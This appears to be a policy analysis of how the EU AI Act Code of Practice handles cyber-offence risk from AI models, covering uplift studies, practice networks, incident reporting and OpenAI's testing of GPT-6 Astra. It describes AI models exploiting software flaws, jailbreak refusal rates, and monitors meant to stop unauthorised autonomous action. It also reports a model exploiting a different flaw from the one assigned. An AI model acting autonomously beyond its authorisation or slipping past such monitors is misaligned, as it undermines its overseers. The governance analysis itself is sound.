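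In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in 2025 increased expected losses. No single factor explained the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out some of the rare, very large losses.

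Some estimates for the ransomware scenario depended heavily on whether human or simulated experts made them. The simulated experts' estimates of the probability that a step succeeds were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models also leave out how defenders would respond, and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards.

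Their baseline also doesn't quite fit a signatory's needs, because it is a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. The difference from that baseline measures the effect of AI as a whole. If every company used it for every new model, each release would appear to cause the whole difference. Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide the risk, so it is probably best to report both comparisons.

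Anterola and colleagues take a similar approach but also account for how the model is released. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then scale the result by how widely attackers can use the model. For a model at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that access would have to fall to about 1.5 per cent of ordinary public access to keep the extra harm below USD 1 billion a year. This implies that public access would cause roughly USD 67 billion of extra harm a year.

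These figures are illustrative because the researchers chose the parameters themselves. The USD 1 billion limit comes from a Californian law on single incidents, while their estimates cover a whole year. Their list of what an auditor would need to measure is more useful. The measures are how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get past monitoring, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. A signatory could collect much of this evidence, and the 5 per cent figure in the invented example would need it as support.

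### What an uplift study found

Uplift studies measure directly what the quantitative models have to estimate. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for penetration testing, attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. They formed 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair an AI coding assistant running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network.

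| | With the model | Without it | Model alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both more findings and a higher severity-weighted score, though the highest score, 158 points, came from someone working without it. The results are good evidence of greater impact but weaker evidence about barriers to entry, because the averages combine people with different amounts of experience. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that an AI assistant helped people without much relevant experience detect intrusions, but that is a defensive task, and the result may not carry over to attacks.

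The model working alone scored higher than the average person using it but never got beyond the outer part of the network. Thirteen people reached the internal systems with the model's help, and 3 reached them without it. A signatory that tested only the model might have concluded that those systems were safe. The model was run only once without a human, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it is a strong argument for including people in tests when the scenario involves human attackers.

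The study also shows how quickly a baseline can become outdated. In the same researchers' survey of 167 people with experience in penetration testing, 159 had used AI tools for it in the previous year. A group that works without AI is a sensible experimental control, but most of those surveyed no longer work that way, and many criminals probably don't either.

### Practice networks with and without defenders

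Evaluators can watch a model attempt a whole attack on a cyber range, which is a practice network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

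AISI reported that a later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve. With so few attempts, chance may explain part of the improvement on the first range, but it is unlikely to explain the success on the second. A signatory that tests an early version and releases a later one needs a safety margin for such changes.

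Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt, and expects that results would still improve with more. A test that allows less computing than the attackers in the scenario could use would break the elicitation rule and make the model look safer than it is.

Neither range had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, states that leading models cannot yet complete a whole attack on such targets by themselves.

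Newer ranges include defences. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking AI agent that knows only where to enter the network faces a defending agent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which offers an open set of ranges, found that leading systems could already complete some realistic attacks and alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. Results like these would be better evidence for the third tier in the invented example than any number of successes on an undefended network.

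Signatories can also use ranges to define measurable tiers. Anterola and colleagues propose that every company should strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on "The Last Ones" is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. However, a single success in any number of runs is enough to meet this requirement. Requiring the lower end to reach a minimum such as 5 per cent would be harder to justify in theory but would prevent one lucky run among many from triggering the tier.

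Models can also reach any fixed tier sooner than expected. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, that length would grow almost sixfold in a year.

### Do test scores measure harm?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers often treat success on hacking tests as direct evidence of risk. Risk also depends on whether criminals adopt the model and how much damage they do with it. Criminals adopt a model if it saves them money, lets them attack more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

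The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle. Studies had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaints centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses.

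The objection is right about scores taken alone, and later research largely accepts it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats different capability measures as separate evidence, not as estimates of how likely real incidents are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defines expected harm as the rate at which a model fails a safety test, multiplied by how often the situation occurs in practice and by the severity of the harm. The test measures only the failure rate, so a model that fails twice as often causes no more expected harm if criminals use it half as often and the harm is equally severe.

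However, the phishing example does not apply easily to the models of 2026, because a model that can take over a whole network removes many obstacles to an attack at once, while a better email removes only a small one. Low scores are still useful, since a model that cannot exploit a flaw even when somebody points to it is unlikely to add much to a sophisticated attack.

A signatory has to decide before release, when nobody has yet used the model in an attack, so waiting for evidence of real harm would not help. Such evidence is also scarce, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues see their risk models as a way to connect scores with harm, and argue that published numbers at least let experts see exactly where they disagree.

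The Code addresses part of the objection by requiring scenarios, estimates of harm and monitoring in addition to tests. But it also requires companies to define the tiers for cyber offence by capabilities, the measure that Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider insufficient. A model's tier can therefore conflict with the other evidence about its risk. A model might reach a high tier even though the company expects few criminals to use it, or stay in a low one even though cheap access makes it popular with them. The Code does not specify which should prevail, so the company must decide when it writes its acceptance criteria and justify its choice.

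## What a signatory must report about cyber offence

A signatory reports its tiers, test results and decisions on cyber offence to the AI Office in two documents, the Framework and the Model Report. If its model is involved in serious harm, incident reports follow. The public receives much less. The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets these terms:

| Document | Recipient | Deadline | What the signatory may leave out |
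|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Office | five business days after the company confirms it | nothing |
| Model Report | AI Office | when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later | only what national security law requires |
| First report on a serious incident | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | only what other EU law requires |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | the public, if necessary | none | details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |

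Small companies may give less detail in the Model Report. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential.

### The Framework and its forecasts

For cyber offence, the Framework contains the company's tiers, the reasons for them, and an outline of the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also describes whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model.

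The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. Tiers are compulsory for cyber offence, so this forecast is too. It can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must include its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model can take over undefended practice networks might estimate a 30 per cent chance of having a model that beats active defenders within six months, and a 70 per cent chance within a year. Companies may draw on joint forecasts with other providers. Under recital (d), the AI Office is to treat such information as subject to change, so an incorrect forecast is probably not a breach in itself.

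The five business days start when the company confirms the Framework, which means completing its own approvals. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office should therefore have the Framework at least about a week before the model goes on the market.

The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, would have given the AI Office earlier warning about individual models. Within four weeks of the same notice, a signatory would have had to send an assessment with all its available forecasts for that model, including the tier it expected the model to reach. The final chapter does not require this assessment. The AI Office can see from the Framework roughly when a model may reach the next cyber tier, but not necessarily which model it will be.

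### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the signatory explains in detail why it considers the risk acceptable, including its safety margin. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For cyber offence, these could include users finding a reliable way past the safeguards, or customers connecting the model to tools it did not have during testing. If a listed condition occurs, the signatory has grounds to update the report.

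The report must also contain the evidence:

- the company's estimates of the risk, comparing the model with its safeguards in place and the fully elicited model;
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any human baselines;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- all safety mitigations and their limitations;
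- available reports from external evaluators, or the reasons why none took part;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The samples let the AI Office check why a model got its score. A model might fail a hacking task because the practice network had a bug or because it refused to try, and neither failure shows that it lacks the skill. Five random samples can also miss rare successes. If a model took over a network in 3 of 100 runs, five randomly chosen runs would include a success only about 14 per cent of the time. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring any runs that materially inform the understanding of the risk, which should include those three. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample.

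The signatory does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. Providers had worried that submitting the report in advance might imply approval, so the chairs clarified in the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, that the report was due only at release. That draft still encouraged companies to send the report two weeks early, but the final text does not. The AI Office may therefore first see a model's hacking results on the day customers get access, so any intervention would come afterwards. The Commission's options include requests for information, access to the model and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

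### Delays, redactions and updates

A signatory may send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. Meanwhile, it must provide an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes to the risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the evaluation results, the samples or the description of safeguards. The AI Office could therefore have the company's argument that attackers will gain little from the model for about three weeks before it can check the evidence. The March draft did not allow any delay.

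That draft also required an unredacted report. The final text allows redactions required by national security laws that apply to the signatory. This exception is especially relevant to cyber offence and weapons, where tests may involve classified information. A signatory cannot redact a finding because it contains trade secrets or because the company considers it too dangerous to share.

The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Possible causes include new tools, more computing power for each task, better testing methods, and serious incidents or near misses, including those involving another company's similar model. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable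 amount of time". It must send the AI Office the update within five business days of the update's confirmation.

A signatory must provide an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. In March the chairs had moved away from fixed intervals and required updates only after material changes. The six-month rule reduces the risk that many small improvements in hacking ability go unreported because none seems material on its own.

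### Deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a reporting duty without a stated period as unenforceable in practice. That slightly overstates the problem, since a six-month delay would surely be undue, but a fixed period is much easier to enforce.

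Signatories accept fixed periods, "save in exceptional circumstances". Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident:

- **Two days** for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights.
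- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A signatory must report harm even if its model was only indirectly involved, or if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code sets deadlines in "business days" for the Framework and the Model Report but in "days" for these reports, so weekends presumably count.

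The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. If the company does not know something yet, it records that. The root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed, can come later.

The company then sends an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident.

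The Commission issued a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the list of information in the Code. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

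Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the EU's data-protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold. A report could still hurt the company if, for instance, the root cause analysis showed that it had skipped a required test.

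### How the five-day deadline arose

The second draft had no deadlines in days and no category for cyber incidents. Signatories were to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure. If someone had already reported an incident under another framework, such as the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the signatory could send that report instead, an option the final text does not offer.

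Stakeholders asked for clearer timelines, and in March the chairs adapted the code's rules from Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. Article 73 has deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days. The chairs added a five-day deadline for cyber incidents without explaining why, and reworded it in July.

| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Event | serious cybersecurity incident involving the model, or theft or escape of its weights | serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of weights and cyberattacks |
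| Is suspicion enough? | not stated | yes, if reasonably likely |
| Start of the five days | awareness of the incident | awareness of the model's involvement |
| Duty to report "immediately" | yes | no |

Naming cyberattacks makes it much clearer that the deadline covers attacks carried out with the model. A company could have read the March wording as mainly about attacks on its own systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from outsiders. The five-day deadline in the final code applies to failures of both kinds.

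The wording is still imprecise, because a cyberattack can fail but a breach usually means that an attacker got in. The deadline applies when the model's involvement "led to" a serious breach, so an attack that the victim's defences stopped is probably a near miss. The chairs also dropped their March definition of "cyberattacks", although this deadline now uses the word.

### A category that the Act lacks

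Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Code's two-, ten- and fifteen-day deadlines apply to these same harms, which do not include a cybersecurity breach.

Many attacks would qualify anyway because of their effects, such as killing a patient, destroying machinery or exposing personal data in violation of EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Act's explanation of the reporting duty, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Use can include misuse by criminals, and "development" suggests that an attack during testing could count too.

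However, some breaches would not fit. If thieves copy a model's weights and do nothing more with them, the theft causes no deaths or infrastructure failures, and it is debatable whether copying a file is serious harm to property.

The Code is better read as adding a category that covers such breaches. A signatory could argue that the Code, like the Act, does not cover them, because its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. But the five-day deadline would then only speed up reports on breaches that already cause one of the four harms, and it would rarely apply to the theft of weights, which it expressly includes.

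A provider that has not signed the Code may therefore have no duty to report a breach that causes none of the four harms, but a signatory has promised to report it. If a signatory fails to do so, the Commission would probably struggle to fine it for that failure alone, because the Act does not require the report. The Commission could still question whether the signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

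### An invented attack on a hospital

On Monday 1 March 2027, a criminal group uses a signatory's model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records and laboratory systems. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere. On 8 March, police find records of the model's use on a seized server and alert the signatory, which traces the records to a customer account the same day. The deadlines therefore run from 8 March, a week after the attack.

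| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 10 March | first report, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
| 13 March | first report, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 18 March | first report on any death |
| 23 March | first report on serious harm to health or property, or on infringements of fundamental-rights rules |
| 7 April | updated report, if the company sent the first one on 10 March |
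| 19 June | final report, if the company resolves the incident on 20 April |

The hardest question is whether the two-day deadline applies. The hospital's network is probably critical infrastructure, because it is necessary for health care. The disruption is serious but hardly irreversible if the hospital restores everything from backups within a week, though it may well be irreversible if the attackers have destroyed the only copy of the records. On 10 March, the company may not know whether the hospital can restore the records.

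The Code allows a signatory to report when it only suspects that its model caused the disruption, but has no similar provision for suspecting that the disruption is permanent. Official guidance does not fill this gap, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes incidents reported under Article 55. The cautious course is to report by 10 March and correct the report later. The five-day deadline limits the damage from a wrong guess, because the AI Office should hear about the attack by 13 March anyway.

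Suppose a patient died in a diverted ambulance, and doctors conclude on 15 March that the delay was probably to blame. The ten days could run from 8 March, when the company learned of its model's role in the attack, or from 15 March, when it could first link the model to the death. Reporting the death by 18 March meets the deadline on either reading. The company has already reported the attack, so it can add the death to that report.

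Even if the company closes the criminals' account, it still has to reassess the risk, and the attack may be a ground for updating the Model Report. If the group got past the safeguards with a simple trick, the company may have to restrict the model under the rules on unacceptable risk. It must keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

### Attacks that nobody reports

In the hospital example, the company finds out, and the deadlines start, only because the police seized a server. Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must make it easier for users and other companies to report them. Even so, a victim usually sees the effects of an attack but not the software that wrote the malicious code.

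Recital (j) calls for record-keeping in advance because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company learns of an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, call the Code's commitment on incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject. For incidents in which somebody compromises an agent, they recommend recording details such as the agent's memory, tool use, and actual and potential degree of autonomy. They note that the same description could also help when an agent causes the harm. The Code requires a chain of events and a root cause analysis but does not list these details about agents.

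Signatories do not have to report near misses separately. Suppose a model helps criminals enter a power company's network, and an engineer disconnects the network minutes before they can cut the supply. If no serious breach has occurred, the signatory has no reporting deadline. The episode would reach the AI Office only through an updated Model Report, or as part of a pattern in a later incident report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a wider debate about whether to make near-miss reports compulsory. Requiring them would create more work for companies and authorities, particularly if staff have to review each report by hand. For cyber offence, a sensible compromise would be to require reports only on near misses that involve critical infrastructure.

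### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make their safeguards less effective. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model. The Code sets no deadline for publication and does not require signatories to publish incident reports.

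The drafts became steadily less demanding. The December 2024 draft required signatories to publish at least their Frameworks and their Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions. Providers objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The following March, the chairs limited publication to where it was necessary to assess or mitigate risk, although they described publication as common practice in the industry. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained that the March draft as a whole moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

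The March version allowed companies to withhold sensitive commercial information only if the harm of disclosing it was disproportionate to the benefit for society. The final version drops this test, so a company could withhold a commercially sensitive result even if disclosing it would help thousands of hospitals to prepare.

### How much to publish about hacking ability

There are good reasons to keep some cyber findings secret. The record of a successful test may contain a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, and a detailed account of what a company's monitoring misses would help criminals avoid detection. Confidential reporting also carries a risk. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of data leaks and attacks on reporting systems. The AI Office will hold unredacted reports from several leading companies, so an intruder could learn the weaknesses of all their safeguards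 at once.

A poorly designed test can make a model look harmless, and outside researchers can notice this only if they know how the company ran the test. The AI Office can check too, but its staff may miss things, and confidentiality limits whom they can consult. Defenders also need information, because a hospital that learns that a new model can take over poorly defended networks has a strong reason to fix its security flaws sooner.

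Most of what outsiders need for these purposes is different from what attackers would want. A company can usually publish the number of runs, the success rate, the computing power and tools allowed, the tier reached and the external evaluators' conclusions without publishing any exploits. It can release technical details once the software's makers have fixed the flaws, as security researchers commonly do.

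It is harder to decide whether a few results should be published. If testers got past the safeguards in 25 per cent of attempts, outsiders can use that figure to judge the company's risk estimate, but criminals can also learn from it that repeated attempts are likely to work. Publishing it is probably still worthwhile, because criminals can discover the same thing by trying.

Measure 10.2 allows this kind of disclosure but does not clearly require it. A company might argue that a few general sentences about its hacking tests are a sufficient summary. External evaluators can also inform the public, because the Code lets them keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality obligations. Their account can be more critical than the company's.

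## How companies' published frameworks treat cyber offence

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before the Code required one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks were voluntary, and each company chose its own risks and thresholds. The Framework that a signatory must give the AI Office has to cover the Code's four risks, but the AI Office keeps it confidential. Outsiders have to rely on summaries, the older policies, and system cards, which are reports companies publish about individual models.

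### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires and the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on an older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which in places goes further than the law.

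OpenAI's document covers two laws, which affects its definition of systemic risk. The definition includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or USD 1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident", whereas Article 3(65) of the AI Act has no such figures. OpenAI presents the figures as an example of severe harm, so its definition could also cover a campaign of smaller attacks. For example, if criminals used a model to break into 20,000 small firms and took €100,000 from each, the total would be €2 billion, but perhaps no single incident would come near the threshold.

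OpenAI copies the Code's definition of cyber offence almost word for word, including both kinds of uplift (lower barriers and greater impact). But it introduces them with "such as by", which normally signals examples, whereas the Code's "This includes" means the definition covers at least these two. The change probably makes little difference as long as OpenAI assesses both.

OpenAI divides cyber offence into three tiers:

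| Tier | What the model can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no more than public sources do, or give material technical help with known methods of attack | Explaining a published exploit; advising attackers on how to keep a campaign going |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by finding and exploiting useful flaws | Scaling up existing attacks; running long, stealthy campaigns |
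| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Directing its own campaign; adapting to strong defences |

A hardened system is one whose owner has added protections and removed easy ways in. Tier 2 largely matches "High" in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 is worded almost the same as "Critical", the framework's top level.

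The Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI calls its thresholds measurable, but the published descriptions contain no numbers and depend on words such as "substantial", "many" and "reasonably hardened". OpenAI also sets test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a tier, but it does not publish these scores in the summary, and it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Two careful evaluators could therefore choose different tiers from the same results.

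The tiers cover increases in the impact of attacks better than they cover lower barriers to attacking. Tier 2 is about removing bottlenecks for small organisations, which helps groups that already carry out attacks to do more. None of the descriptions mentions lone beginners, although a model that automates a whole attack would help them. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons covers lower barriers more clearly, because it depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021.

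That fixed date also prevents a problem that the cyber tiers have. Tier 1 compares the model with "publicly available resources", which now include capable models that anyone can download. As those models improve, more hacking help counts as publicly available, so a new model can stay in Tier 1 while giving attackers far more help than they had in 2021.

OpenAI's rule on skipping six-monthly updates to its Model Reports is also looser than the Code's, because it covers only material changes in a model's capabilities and leaves out changes in its tendencies and access to tools. A model that gained access to a command line might have the same capabilities as before but be much more useful to an attacker. Another OpenAI rule would probably cover this case, because it requires an update if new integrations into OpenAI's own systems materially increase risk.

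### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's models passed through the upper levels quickly:

- **December 2025.** OpenAI was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On capture-the-flag tasks, scores had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.
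- **February 2026.** OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.
- **6 August.** It concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra, and announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **1 September.** After more tests, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).
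- **3 September.** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's public summary lacks the forecast of higher tiers that the Code requires. The December statement would not be enough because it has no date range or probabilities. The confidential Framework may well contain a proper forecast, since a summary does not have to include everything.

The December figures also show why forecasts based on one test can quickly become useless. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag test because its models scored too high for it to be informative.

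The Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not reached. In May, Tier 3 met that requirement for OpenAI. If Astra's Critical rating also puts it in Tier 3, as the matching wording suggests, OpenAI needs a higher tier to comply, and its published summary has none. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and may have given the AI Office a revised version with a fourth tier.

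A fourth tier would have to describe something Astra cannot do. Reliable success against the most heavily protected targets would be a natural choice, because outside testers found that Astra failed against them.

### What the Critical level required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at the two upper levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model.

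The second rule affected Astra before any customer could use it. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model and tightened access to them. It monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop a task. Before wider use inside the company, the model also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions. Work that did not comply with these rules stopped until it did.

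For the release, OpenAI named two ways the model could cause severe harm: criminals could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised action by itself. The Code's definition of cyber offence doesn't make clear whether it covers the second, but OpenAI avoids this problem in practice by requiring safeguards against both.

To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added automatic filters, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered high-risk. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers got the most advanced security functions first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. To prevent unauthorised action by the model itself, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

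These measures had costs. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned users that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

OpenAI does not stop when a model reaches its highest published tier, and the Code allows this. When one did, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and restricted access, but still released the model broadly. Whether that was right depends on how well the safeguards work, which the tier descriptions don't cover.

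### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated benchmarks, long tests under expert supervision, and tests by an outside company.

The ExploitBench benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the later fix. It must then turn the flaw into an attack, and the grader checks for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full marks.

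Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspects the score is too high because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers did not yet know about. This second version gives the AI Office much better evidence than the perfect score does, because the model could not have memorised the answers.

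Several other tests allow a direct comparison between the two models:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 program files function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
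| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios (10 challenges, solved at least once) | 9 | 6 |

All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days, so recall of known flaws can explain little of Astra's result there. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

The supervised tests come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code of a target, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

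The first target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The second target was the core of a hardened operating system. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

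OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. *Path to Astra* says the model combined several flaws into one attack, while the system card says the finished attack relied on a single flaw. The difference doesn't affect the classification, and someone with the records of the run could quickly check which account is correct.

### Is that "many" hardened systems?

A browser and an operating system are important targets, but two successes do not clearly amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber results add more real software, though not all of it was hardened.

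Irregular's findings were more mixed than OpenAI's. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Astra was also no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, with average success rates of 52 and 51 per cent respectively.

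The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI could also have chosen the higher level as a precaution, since its policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. However, on 1 September it stated that Astra met the threshold, a stronger claim than it had made in August.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's decision. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a new practice network called Zero Energy. Its designers had modelled likely threats, reviewed the network's security, and planted no way in, so an AI model had to find a route by itself. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

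GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. It took as little as five hours, according to the headline figure in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with only 12 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate starts at about 74 per cent.

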